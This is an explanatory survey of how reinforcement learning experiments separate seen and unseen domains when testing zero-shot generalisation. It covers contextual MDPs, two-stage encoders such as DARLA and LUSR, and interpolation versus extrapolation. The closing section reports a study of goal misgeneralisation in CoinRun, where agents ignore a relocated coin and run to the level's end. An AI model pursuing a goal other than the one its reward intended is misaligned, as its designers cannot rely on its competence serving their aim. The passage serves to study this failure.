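# Seen and unseen domains in tests of whether an agent generalises

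## What is a domain, and when has an agent seen it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt at the task (an episode), usually with later rewards counting for less. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

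Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021) give a typical case in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*. They trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, to follow a curvy road without hitting anything or leaving its lane. The car received a front-camera image and its current speed, and controlled its throttle and steering. It practised driving only in the late evening. The researchers then tested it at clear noon and in hard rain, with no further training.

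The meaning of a good score at noon depends on how much the car's training had already used data from noon. The policy had never earned a reward at noon, but the car also had an encoder, a second learned part that compressed each camera image into a short description for the policy. The researchers trained the encoder beforehand on a collection of images. If that collection included pictures of noon, then noon was new to the policy but not to the encoder. The phrase "tested in a new environment" could describe the test whether or not the collection included such pictures.

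### From one environment to many

For a long time, hardly any reinforcement learning researchers had to decide whether an agent had seen a domain, because they trained and tested agents in the same environment. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites two popular benchmarks, the Atari video games and the MuJoCo physics simulations, that test a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in. Supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, routinely keeps test data separate from training data. In older work on reinforcement learning, "generalisation" meant handling unfamiliar situations within one environment.

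When researchers made slight changes to a game, policies did badly, and they often failed even when only the random seed that sets up the start was new. This matters in practice because current agents need a great deal of trial and error, some of it dangerous. People therefore train them in simulators or on recorded data before deploying them, and the policy has to work reasonably well as soon as it is deployed. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, still describes agents as typically unable to move to settings even slightly different from the one they trained in.

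Testing an agent somewhere else requires a way of writing down what "somewhere else" is. The usual tool is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak and colleagues introduced in 2015 and which remains the common frame in 2026. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment: its states, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), the rewards, and the distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds a variable, the context, which takes a value at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Kirk and colleagues write the whole thing as

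$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c))$$

Here $S'$ is the set of underlying states, $A$ the set of actions, $O$ the set of observations, $R$ the reward function and $T$ the dynamics. $C$ is the set of contexts, and $p(c)$ is the probability of context $c$. The function $\phi$ produces the observation from the state and the context, and $p(s'|c)$ is the distribution of starting states in context $c$. The definition keeps the context fixed within an episode by giving any transition to another context probability zero.

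The context can change four parts of a task. In driving, a different town changes the starting states, a different road surface changes the dynamics, different weather or a different time of day changes the observations, and a different destination changes the rewards. Only the set of actions must stay the same.

A domain is the environment with the context held at one value, such as this road on a dry evening. The properties that make up the context, such as time of day, rainfall, camera angle and tyre grip, are called factors of variation. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017), a paper on an early agent that learned its vision separately from its behaviour, describes these factors as the settings a graphics engine would need to draw a scene. Higgins, Pal and colleagues, like Xing and colleagues, use "domain" more narrowly, for environments that share their actions and have nearly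 the same dynamics and rewards, so they differ mainly in what the agent observes. A change from noon to evening fits this narrower definition well, but a change from dry weather to rain fits it less well, at least on a real road, where rain also lengthens the braking distance.

Some contexts do not divide into named factors. In Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, the context is just the random seed that generates the level. The standard protocol trains an agent on 200 fixed seeds and tests it on the full range. A researcher can hold out seeds but has little control over how the held-out levels differ from the training levels.

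Separately, an agent may not be able to tell which context it is in. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 exactly when the two differ. An agent without access to the context cannot work out the right action, however long it trains. Similarly, a car's camera shows that it is raining but not how worn the tyres are. So an agent can fail in a new domain because it lacks information, and choosing the training images more carefully would not fix this.

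Biedenkapp also objects to the rule that the context stays fixed for a whole episode. A robot that steps off the pavement to let a pedestrian pass may move onto grass, which has different friction, in the middle of an episode, and its own choices drain its battery. The objection is fair as a point about the world, but a fixed context is convenient for testing and hard to give up, because it lets a researcher give each episode one label and so keep training and test domains apart.

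### The zero-shot objective and the generalisation gap

Take a set of training contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{\text{test}}$. The agent may interact with the training contexts only, usually for a limited number of steps. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return over the test contexts:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\left[G(\pi, c)\right]$$

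where $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of the policy in context $c$, and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution over test contexts. Kirk and colleagues call this problem zero-shot policy transfer. The formal definition does not require the two sets to be disjoint, although Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, describe testing on held-out contexts as the typical arrangement.

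"Zero-shot" means zero practice shots, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it. Transfer learning and meta-learning usually allow the agent several episodes in the test setting to adjust. Zero-shot tests don't, but the agent can still use memory within an episode. For example, a driving policy that keeps track of recent events may detect in the first few bends that the car's brakes are weak, and brake earlier from then on. The network itself stays frozen. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, test without parameter updates, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) likewise rules out gradient updates, the small corrections by which a network learns.

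The generalisation gap compares the two sides. If $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ is the same average taken over the training contexts, then

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

so a large positive gap means that the policy loses much of its return when the domain changes. The CARLA results can serve for a worked case. One of the agents that Xing and colleagues used for comparison, with a standard image-compressing network as its encoder, scored 1,113.90 in the evening, 674.42 at noon and 846.14 in hard rain. With equal weight on the two test domains its test average is 760.28 and its gap about 354. The agent they were proposing scored 1,125.06 in the evening and more than that in both of the other conditions (1,175.61 and 1,270.32), which makes its gap about minus 98. These are small samples, ten episodes from the best of three trained models, so the sign of the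 second gap deserves less trust than the size of the first. Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap as a companion to the test return and not as a substitute for it.

### Degrees of exposure

Neither formula refers to the encoder. The objective is defined as if training were a single process that either includes a domain or doesn't. That is adequate for an agent that learns everything at once from rewards, but many agents learn in two stages. In the representation stage, the encoder learns to map raw observations to a compact internal description, usually from images without rewards. In the policy stage, the agent learns which actions to take given that description. Higgins and colleagues call these stages learning to see and learning to act, and in their main design the encoder stays frozen while the agent learns to act.

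A domain can therefore contribute to one stage and not to the other. Xing and colleagues made this explicit in a simpler racing game by sorting their test domains according to whether the encoder had trained on images from them. Their three categories, applied to the car, look like this:

| Domain | In the representation stage? | In the policy stage? | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain | Yes | Yes | Late evening |
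| Seen target domain | Yes | No | Noon, if the encoder trained on noon images |
| Unseen target domain | No | No | Hard rain, if no rain images entered either stage |

A domain no longer counts as unseen if researchers use test scores on it to choose between versions of the agent, even if the agent never trained on an image from it.

The middle row matters because images alone, without rewards, can do much to prepare an agent for a domain. If the encoder trains only on evening pictures, nothing constrains how it describes a bend at noon, and the policy may receive a description unlike any it trained on. If noon pictures are added to the representation stage, the encoder can learn to treat brightness as a detail that varies and give the same bend nearly the same description at either hour, so little of the policy's input at noon is new. Xing and colleagues aim for roughly this. Their encoder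 separates what is common to all its training domains from what is peculiar to each, and the policy receives only the common part. Success at noon would then show that the encoder can align domains it has trained on. In hard rain, with no rain pictures in training, the encoder itself would have to generalise.

Xing and colleagues list noon and rain as target domains for the CARLA car but don't say whether either is seen or unseen, and this can't be determined from the scores.

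Mesbah and Wu offer some evidence that a model's accuracy in unseen places depends heavily on how observations are represented. They trained two methods, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a small grid world and tested them in the other rooms. Both methods learn a model that predicts the result of an action, and the test measured the error of those predictions, not the return. When the observation gave the agent's global position and direction, the error grew in the unseen rooms, especially where the coordinates were far outside the training range. When it gave distances to nearby obstacles, the error stayed much more stable. The rules of movement were the same throughout. Mesbah and Wu chose these observations by hand, and they call the distance version an optimistic reference because its design already makes it insensitive to a shift of location. In a two-stage agent, the representation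 is learned from the training images, so it matters where they came from.

An agent may also encounter test situations while its policy is being trained. Weltevrede and colleagues used a similar four-room grid, in which a context specifies the agent's starting position and direction, the goal, and the position of the doorways. They trained an agent on 40 contexts and tested it on two further sets. In the first set, only the agent's starting position and direction were new, so the agent could have reached the same situations by exploring during training. In the second, the doorways were also new, so it could not have. Both sets were formally held out, but the agent may have already encountered most of the situations in the first. More exploration during training raised the test return on both sets and left the training return largely unchanged. Visiting the test situations during training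 cannot explain the improvement on the second set, which Weltevrede and colleagues attribute to better internal representations.

In robotics, the two stages have since become harder to tell apart. A common method is to take a general policy already trained on many tasks and environments, fine-tune it on one new task, and test it on variations of that task, such as other viewpoints or lighting. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) starts from this method. The first stage here teaches actions as well as vision, so the policy may already have seen full demonstrations under a lighting condition that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Outsiders cannot check this when the earlier data is proprietary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore asks that any split between training and test conditions account for overlap through pretraining, fine-tuning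 and the choice of which saved version of the model to test.

### Zero-shot testing and domain adaptation

Domain adaptation here means using data from the target domain to fit the agent to it. The data need not include rewards; a batch of images is enough. Kirk and colleagues' zero-shot setting allows neither extra training in the test environments nor any data from them, and they mention using unlabelled data from those environments as a way to relax the zero-shot assumption. By that standard, a test in a seen target domain is a case of domain adaptation, not a zero-shot test, even though the adaptation happened before the policy existed.

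Kirk and colleagues use "domain adaptation" for a family of methods that need data from the target domain. Higgins and colleagues describe their own test as "zero-shot domain adaptation", which is close to a contradiction in Kirk and colleagues' terms. The disagreement is mostly about words, because Higgins and colleagues use "domain adaptation" for a problem in which the inputs change and the reward structure stays largely intact, and "zero-shot" adds that the policy isn't retrained. Xing and colleagues put "domain adaptation" in their title and write about zero-shot policy transfer in the text, and they use these terms for both seen and unseen targets.

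"Zero-shot" is also used when an agent faces a new task in a familiar environment. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the environment's dynamics stay the same and only the reward function changes. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* uses a thermostat to distinguish a new task from new dynamics. An agent trained to hold a building at 22°C faces a new task if it must now hold that building at 18°C, and new dynamics if it must hold a different building at 22°C. The car at noon fits neither case, because the change is mainly visual.

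The label "seen" is no more reliable. *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026), a benchmark for flying agents, has a "seen" split that consists of new routes through scenes from the training set. In the table's terms, these are fresh episodes in a source domain, where the agent has had its full training, rather than in a seen target domain, where it has had only the pictures. Scores for "seen" environments in two papers can reflect quite different amounts of prior exposure, so readers have to check the label against what went into each stage of training.

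## How do experiments keep the domains used to learn a representation apart from new ones?

The usual method is to train the encoder first, freeze it, and then train the policy, so that policy training can't change how the agent represents an image. Researchers can then list the domains that supplied images for the encoder and those in which the policy earned rewards, and check any test domain against both lists. Higgins and colleagues trained their 2017 agent, DARLA, this way, and Xing and colleagues later used the same order of training.

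### DARLA: vision first, then behaviour

Higgins and colleagues use an invented example to explain why they use two stages. Suppose oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red rooms in the source domain, and the agent earns rewards for picking up oranges. An agent that learns vision and behaviour together has no reason to distinguish the fruit from the room. It may learn a rule like "orange in blue is good, apple in red is bad", which is useless once oranges appear in red rooms. If the encoder represented the fruit and the room separately, the policy could learn to ignore the room.

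To get such an encoder, the first stage trains a β-VAE (a kind of variational autoencoder) on images without rewards. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, the code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The β-VAE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

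where $q$ is the encoder and $p(x|z)$ the decoder. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the codes depart from a fixed reference distribution, $p(z)$, in which all the numbers are independent of one another. A large β pushes the encoder to use few numbers and to give each a separate job, such as the colour of the room or the type of object. Researchers call the result a disentangled representation. The price is lost detail. In one environment the objects disappeared from the rebuilt images, so Higgins and colleagues stopped comparing images pixel by pixel and compared them through the features of a second network instead.

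In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the frozen encoder's codes, using only the source domain. In the third, the researchers run the agent in the target domain without further training.

The first test used DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game environment. The agent had 60 seconds to collect objects in a room with pink or green walls. Cans and balloons gave a reward of +1, and hats and cakes gave −1. In the source domain, balloons and cakes appeared in both rooms, but cans and hats appeared only in the green one. The target domain put cans and hats in the pink room, so the agent had to apply what it had learned about them in the green room.

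The encoder's training images covered more than the source domain. Higgins and colleagues deliberately included every type of object in every room, because otherwise the encoder might have learned a false link between, say, hats and green walls. According to their appendix, the images did not include the exact target scene, which had cans and hats together in the pink room. But they did show cans and hats separately in the pink room, so the target domain was very nearly a seen one for the encoder, and the pairing of object and room was new only to the policy.

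The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper close to an object. The encoder trained on four million simulated frames. In both training stages the researchers chose the object's colour at random, but discarded any colour close to one of the ten reserved for the test (within 10% of the colour range). The test's camera positions and angles came from a new distribution that hardly overlapped with the training one. Here the encoder as well as the policy faced new colours and camera views, although every reserved colour was still fairly close to some training colours. In a third test the agent controlled a real arm. The colours and camera angles came from the training ranges, but neither training stage had used real images.

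The table gives the average reward per episode in each target domain for agents that used one learning algorithm, A3C.

| Encoder | DeepMind Lab: new pairing | Simulated arm: new colours and cameras | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the policy, on source rewards | 5.32 | 97.64 | 94.56 |
| Denoising autoencoder, frozen | 6.74 | 85.15 | 100.72 |
| Entangled β-VAE (low β), frozen | 15.66 | 84.77 | 59.99 |
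| DARLA's β-VAE, left unfrozen | 1.40 | 86.59 | 99.25 |
| DARLA's β-VAE, frozen | 19.70 | 100.85 | 108.20 |

In DeepMind Lab, DARLA scored nearly four times as much as the agent in the top row. But DARLA's encoder had been trained on images of a can in the pink room, which that agent had never received, so the comparison mixes the effects of a better representation and extra exposure. The entangled and denoising encoders are a fairer comparison because they trained on the same images as DARLA's. Both did worse, so exposure alone doesn't explain the result. Still, the entangled encoder scored 15.66, closing most of the gap between the top-row agent and DARLA. It closed less of the gap with DQN and Episodic Control, the two other algorithms that Higgins and colleagues tried.

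On the simulated arm, DARLA beat the agent in the top row by only 3%, and the other two frozen encoders did worse than that agent. The object's colour and the camera already varied from episode to episode in the source domain, which probably prepared even an agent without a separate representation stage for similar changes.

The two tests support different claims. The DeepMind Lab result shows that a policy can carry what it learned about an object into another room if its encoder already handles that object in that room. It gives no evidence about a room of a third colour. The arm result also applies to vision, because no stage had used the test colours, but DARLA had little advantage in that test. The paper's headline figure, a median improvement of 270.3% over the baseline agents, is exactly the improvement from 5.32 to 19.70 in DeepMind Lab, the test in which the encoder had the most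 prior exposure. The improvement on the real arm was 14%.

The unfrozen row shows that freezing also affects performance. When the policy stage could still adjust DARLA's encoder, the DeepMind Lab score with A3C fell to 1.40. Higgins and colleagues think the encoder overfitted to the source domain. With DQN, however, the unfrozen version scored higher than the frozen one (13.36 against 10.25), which they do not explain. Freezing also lowered DARLA's scores in the source domain to roughly 20% below those of agents with an adjustable encoder.

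### LUSR: a code in two parts

A disentangled code stores the colour of the room separately, but the policy can still use it. Xing and colleagues' method, latent unified state representation (LUSR), gives the policy only the domain-general part of the code, $g$ (such as the shape of the road), and withholds the domain-specific part, $d$ (such as the colour of the grass).

Getting the right information into each part of the representation is difficult without labels for road shapes or colours. Xing and colleagues used an existing model, the cycle-consistent variational autoencoder, which trains in two cycles and requires only that the images be grouped by domain.

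In the forward cycle, the encoder takes two images from one domain and produces $(g_1, d_1)$ and $(g_2, d_2)$. The training procedure swaps the domain-specific parts, and the decoder must rebuild the first image from $(g_1, d_2)$ and the second from $(g_2, d_1)$. Suppose the first image shows a left bend and the second a straight road, both on green grass. Since $d_2$ comes from the image of the straight road, it cannot help the decoder draw the left bend, so $g_1$ has to contain the bend. The green can be in $d$ because it is the same in both images.

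This alone would not keep the green out of $g$. That is the purpose of the reverse cycle, which combines one randomly drawn $g$ with two different domain-specific parts. The decoder turns each combination into an image, and the encoder turns both images back into codes. The two should agree on the domain-general part, so the training minimises

$$\left\| \text{Enc}_g(\text{Dec}(g, d_1)) - \text{Enc}_g(\text{Dec}(g, d_2)) \right\|_1$$

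where $\text{Enc}_g$ is the encoder's domain-general output. If the colour of the grass leaked into $g$, the two results would differ and the loss would rise. As a check, Xing and colleagues combined the $d$ of one image with the $g$ of another. The decoder produced a picture with the colours of the first and the road of the second.

They tested the method mainly in CarRacing, a simple driving game that the agent plays from pixels, with seven versions:

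- A1, the original game, was the source domain.
- B1 to B4 were the seen target domains. B1 and B2 changed colours, such as those of the background, the car or the road. B3 and B4 changed colours and also added patterns, for example a red blob at a fixed position in B4.
- C1 and C2 were the unseen target domains. C1 combined all the variations from B1 to B4. C2 had a background colour that appeared nowhere else.

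The researchers trained the encoder on 100,000 images from A1 and 100,000 from each of the four B versions. They then trained the policy only in A1, for 10 million steps. They trained three models per method and ran each for 100 episodes in every version.

Four other methods served for comparison. DARLA was run with several values of β, and the table gives the results for β = 30. VAE-Embedding uses the whole code of an ordinary variational autoencoder. CURL trains its encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of one image and dissimilar codes to different images. The fourth method uses CycleGAN, an image translator, to repaint each target image in the style of the source before the policy receives it. Each cell of the table gives the average score and, in brackets, the transfer ratio, which is that score divided by the method's score in A1.

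| Method | A1 (source) | B1 (seen) | B2 (seen) | B3 (seen) | B4 (seen) | C1 (unseen) | C2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 804 (1.00) | 807 (1.00) | 803 (1.00) | 782 (0.97) | 679 (0.84) | 801 (0.99) |
| DARLA (β = 30) | 851 | 835 (0.98) | 819 (0.96) | −61 (−0.07) | −73 (−0.09) | −73 (−0.09) | 807 (0.95) |
| VAE-Embedding | 817 | 617 (0.76) | 283 (0.35) | 485 (0.59) | 224 (0.27) | 333 (0.41) | 595 (0.73) |
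| CURL | 749 | 560 (0.75) | −44 (−0.06) | −55 (−0.07) | −32 (−0.04) | −113 (−0.15) | −69 (−0.09) |
| CycleGAN | 709 | 708 (1.00) | 704 (0.99) | 714 (1.01) | 712 (1.00) | 715 (1.01) | 672 (0.95) |

LUSR kept 97% to 100% of its source score in the domains that supplied images for its encoder, but only 84% in C1. C1 combines all the earlier changes without adding a new kind, yet LUSR lost more there than anywhere else. The B columns alone could have supported a claim that LUSR transfers with almost no loss. LUSR also lost almost nothing in C2, which was unseen, so an unseen domain is not necessarily hard.

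DARLA's row shows this more clearly. It keeps 95% of its source score in the unseen C2 but fails completely in the seen B3. VAE-Embedding also did better in C2 than in three of the four seen domains. Xing and colleagues observe that DARLA copes better with changes of colour than with new patterns. This fits the whole row, since B1, B2 and C2 change only colours, while B3, B4 and C1 include patterns. DARLA's score is therefore predicted by the type of change, not by whether the domain was seen. "Seen" means only that the encoder was trained on images from the domain, which doesn't guarantee that it learned to describe them in a way the policy can use.

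The policy stage also contributes to such failures. Xing and colleagues tested every method every million training steps. LUSR and CycleGAN transferred about equally well throughout, but the transfer scores of DARLA and VAE-Embedding gradually fell as their policies trained for longer in A1. The encoders were no longer changing, so the likely cause, as Xing and colleagues say, is that the policies came to rely more and more on domain-specific features in the codes.

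### What the LUSR paper leaves open

CycleGAN's ratio of 1.01 in C1 is the best in the table, but it is hard to interpret. An image translator of this kind learns from two collections of images, one in the source style and one in the target style. To translate C1 into A1, it would normally train on images of C1. If it did, CycleGAN had already seen C1, which was an unseen domain for LUSR. The paper describes in detail the images it collected for LUSR but does not say which ones trained the translators. The shared column headings imply that the encoders of DARLA, VAE-Embedding and CURL used the same 500,000 images, but the paper does not state this.

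The second gap is that the LUSR paper does not label noon and hard rain in CARLA as seen or unseen. The policy trained there for just 50,000 steps because the simulator is slow. DARLA's score fell from 842 in the evening to 194 at noon and 188 in the rain, and CURL's fell from 1,112 to 44 and 74. CycleGAN scored about 333 in all three conditions, which is consistent but poor. There is some reason to infer that the encoder's training data included at least one of the two target conditions, because LUSR needs several domains to learn what is peculiar to each, and the paper names only these three conditions for CARLA. This does not establish which one was included.

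In *Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran LUSR, DARLA and CycleGAN in CARLA and stated which weather they used in each stage. They trained the policy only at clear noon and the representation on images of both clear noon and hard rain at noon. Three kinds of sunset weather appeared in neither stage. They collected 10,000 images per domain for the older methods. Their own method, PVA, trains a network to redraw every image as if it came from one chosen domain. It used only 100 images, but it builds on CLIP, a model that others had pretrained on a web-scale collection of captioned pictures.

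| Method | Clear noon (source) | Hard rain, noon (seen) | Clear sunset (unseen) | Wet, cloudy sunset (unseen) | Soft rain, sunset (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 1,997 | 776 | 2,079 | 583 | 534 |
| DARLA | 1,207 | 1,257 | 450 | 163 | 1,060 |
| CycleGAN | 1,982 | 1,529 | 277 | 637 | 657 |
| PVA | 2,005 | 1,826 | 2,178 | 1,776 | 1,789 |

CycleGAN kept most of its score in the rain but lost most of it in all three unseen conditions. Gao and colleagues conclude that translation methods can handle only the two domains they translate between. This makes a ratio of 1.01 in a truly unseen domain look less likely, though it doesn't prove that the CarRacing translators had trained on C1, since the games and the training set-ups differ.

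LUSR's results fit the label "seen" as poorly as DARLA's did in CarRacing. LUSR lost more than half its score in rain, which its encoder had trained on, but lost nothing in a clear sunset, which was new to it. In the original CARLA experiment, LUSR scored higher in hard rain than in the source domain. The two experiments used different reward functions and source weather, so their scores can't be compared directly. But they do show that exposure to rain doesn't guarantee good driving in rain.

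Gao and colleagues also group clear noon and hard rain as "seen domains", although the policy trained in only one of them. Averaging the two columns would mix the source score with a transfer score.

### Where later work draws the line

*Efficient Policy Adaptation with Contrastive Prompt Ensemble for Embodied Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest definitions of seen and unseen domains among later two-stage experiments. It separates them as Xing and colleagues did, but states the split explicitly for both stages and uses many more domains: 4 source domains, 30 seen targets and 10 unseen targets, which differ in properties such as camera position, stride length and lighting. Its method, ConPE, also starts from CLIP. For each property, ConPE learns a small extra input, called a visual prompt, that makes CLIP's description of an image less sensitive to that property.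 ConPE trains the prompts on ten episodes of expert demonstrations per property. Exposure to seen domains is therefore richer here than in CarRacing, where the encoder trained on randomly collected images.

With these definitions, the gap between two methods can differ between seen and unseen targets. When the task was to find an object in a simulated home, ConPE succeeded in 83.3% of attempts in seen targets, compared with 77.6% for EmbCLIP, a rival that also uses CLIP's encoder. In unseen targets, the figures were 79.7% and 59.0%. Testing only in seen targets would have shown a gap of about 6 points instead of 21.

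EmbCLIP, which takes its representation from the pretrained CLIP encoder, fell by nearly 19 points from the first group of target domains to the second. If it used that encoder unchanged, its representation stage included neither group, so some of the gap between the "seen" and "unseen" columns would reflect harder test domains rather than a lack of exposure. A baseline with equal exposure to both groups is a useful control because its drop estimates how much harder the second group is.

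On the second of two CARLA maps, by contrast, five of the six methods that Choi and colleagues compared scored higher in unseen targets than in seen ones. LUSR scored 1,174 in seen targets and 2,159 in unseen ones. ConPE scored 2,423 and 2,513, both above its source score of 2,277. The seen scores varied widely (LUSR's has a spread of 914), and each average rests on three training runs. Keeping a domain out of training is unlikely to improve driving in it, so the ten unseen combinations of weather and time of day were probably easier.

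Hearn, Jayanthi and Ha (2022), in *Unified State Representation Learning under Data Augmentation*, used no seen target domains. Their agent, USRA, builds on LUSR but collects images only in the source domain and alters them to imitate other domains. It also keeps adjusting the encoder during the policy stage. They tested it on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure that must walk forward, with changes of colour and moving backgrounds. USRA scored 949 in the source domain and 948 under the harder colour changes, compared with 374 and 150 for LUSR.

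An encoder may have trained on a domain and still lack images of the situations that matter there, which a list of training domains does not show. LUSR scored low even in its source domain, and Hearn and colleagues blame the images. A policy that acts at random had collected them, so they covered little of what a competent walker encounters, and the frozen encoder could not learn from new ones. Higgins and colleagues had a milder form of this problem in DeepMind Lab. Close-ups of walls would have dominated their data, so they gave the image-collecting agent a rule for avoiding walls.

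Some work from 2025 and 2026 separates tasks rather than domains. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, only the reward changes, and the test begins immediately after pretraining, with no fine-tuning and no explicit planning at test time. This keeps pretraining cleanly separate from the test, but an agent can meet these conditions in an environment whose every colour and camera angle was in the pretraining data.

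*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same general scheme with images as input. Its agents pretrain on four datasets and are then tested on 16 control tasks, grouped into four "domains" of four tasks each. At evaluation, each agent receives 10,000 transitions (recorded steps) specific to the new task and uses them to compute a skill vector, which tells its policy which behaviour to produce. The paper calls this zero-shot generalisation, though it would not qualify under the stricter rule, which bars all data from the test setting. The agent receives these transitions only after its encoder and policy have been trained, so an account of what such an agent has been exposed to needs to list test-time data separately from the encoder's and the policy's training data.

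## What exactly is held out: a value, a combination or a whole factor?

A record of the domains used in each training stage shows whether a test domain is new, but not in what way. Heavy rain at noon may be new to a self-driving car because its training included only drizzle, included heavy rain only at night, or included no rain at all. These are different tests, and an agent that passes one may well fail another.

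### Friction and gravity

Kirk and colleagues explain the differences with a simulated environment that has two factors, the friction coefficient $f$ and the strength of gravity $g$. In each training episode, one factor takes a value between 0.5 and 1 while the other is fixed at 1. The agent therefore experiences low friction and low gravity, but never together.

Interpolation means testing within what the training covered, as in the domain (0.5, 1), where friction is 0.5 and gravity is 1. Extrapolation means testing at values outside the training range, as in (1.1, 1.5), where both values are above it. The domain (0.5, 0.5) is a new combination, because the agent trained on each value but not on the pair.

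The survey defines new combinations in two ways, and the definitions disagree about this very example. A figure caption describes them as values that training covered separately but not together, which fits (0.5, 0.5). The main text requires the test domain to lie inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains every training domain. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1):

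$$f \le 1, \qquad g \le 1, \qquad f + g \ge 1.5$$

The two values in (0.5, 0.5) add up to only 1, so the point is outside the triangle and would count as extrapolation. The survey's other example of a new combination, (0.5, 0.9), is also outside it. "Familiar values, new combination" is the better definition because it matches the survey's examples and also works for factors without a natural order, such as the type of object in a room, which have no in-between values for a hull to contain.

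But the hull captures a difference that the simpler definition misses. On level ground, friction slows a sliding object at a rate proportional to $f \times g$. This product is at least 0.5 in every training domain and everywhere in the triangle. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.25, so the object slides twice as far as in the most slippery training domain. The agent has seen both values in training but not their joint effect, so this is a much harder test than (0.8, 0.8), which is also a new combination.

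| Test domain (friction, gravity) | What is new | Type of test | Inside the hull? | $f \times g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Nothing | Interpolation | Yes | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | The pair | New combination | Yes | 0.64 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | The pair | New combination | No | 0.25 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | The friction value | Extrapolation | No | 0.1 |
| (1.1, 1.5) | Both values | Extrapolation | No | 1.65 |

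Friction and gravity both varied in training. A held-out factor stays constant throughout training. The slope of the ground is one example, if every training episode was on flat ground. Formally, this is extrapolation from a range of a single value. But an agent that trained at several levels of friction had some chance to learn what friction does, whereas training only on flat ground gives an agent no information about slopes. In the most extreme design, an agent trains in one domain and is tested in many. According to Kirk and colleagues, benchmarks with this design concentrate on visual changes because the problem is so difficult.

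Papers define these categories differently. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call it interpolation when all the test values fall within the limits of the training values. If those limits apply to each factor separately, (0.5, 0.5) is interpolation. The same domain can therefore count as interpolation, a new combination or extrapolation, depending on the paper, so it's safer to check the values than to rely on the label.

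### What held-out seeds can show

In Procgen's 16 games, a researcher can choose only random seeds, and so can't make any of these distinctions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced the games, explains that the level generator decides the layout, the graphics, and where and when characters and objects appear. The usual protocol is the easy mode, in which an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) also describes a hard mode, with 500 levels and 200 million steps.

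This is a good test of memorisation. With only 200 levels, an agent can learn a sequence of moves for each one without learning to play the game, and such an agent will score poorly on new levels. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, shows a significant gap between training and test scores in all 16 games.

However, the gap can't be traced to a particular factor. If an agent's score falls by a third on new levels that differ from the training levels in layout, graphics and enemy positions, the agent may handle new layouts well and fail because of unfamiliar backgrounds, or the other way round. Kirk and colleagues note that the number of training levels is the only meaningful choice a researcher has in such an environment. To measure the effect of one factor, the researcher would have to label the generated levels afterwards or take the generator apart. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments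 that combine generated content with direct control. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a generator lays out the levels but the researcher can set their visual features. In MiniHack, the researcher can specify any part of a level and leave the rest to the generator.

Testing on new seeds is also limited because the same program generates both the training and test levels. Any feature it puts in every level appears in both sets, so an agent can score highly on new seeds while depending completely on that feature.

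### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin's position was a constant of this kind. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure generalisation. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. Every level comes from a seed, but the coin is always at the far right. With enough levels and training time, agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all levels.

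Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, 200 times as many levels as in Procgen's hard mode. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new domain but pursues something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. Running to the end and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training, and would have done so on any number of new seeds.

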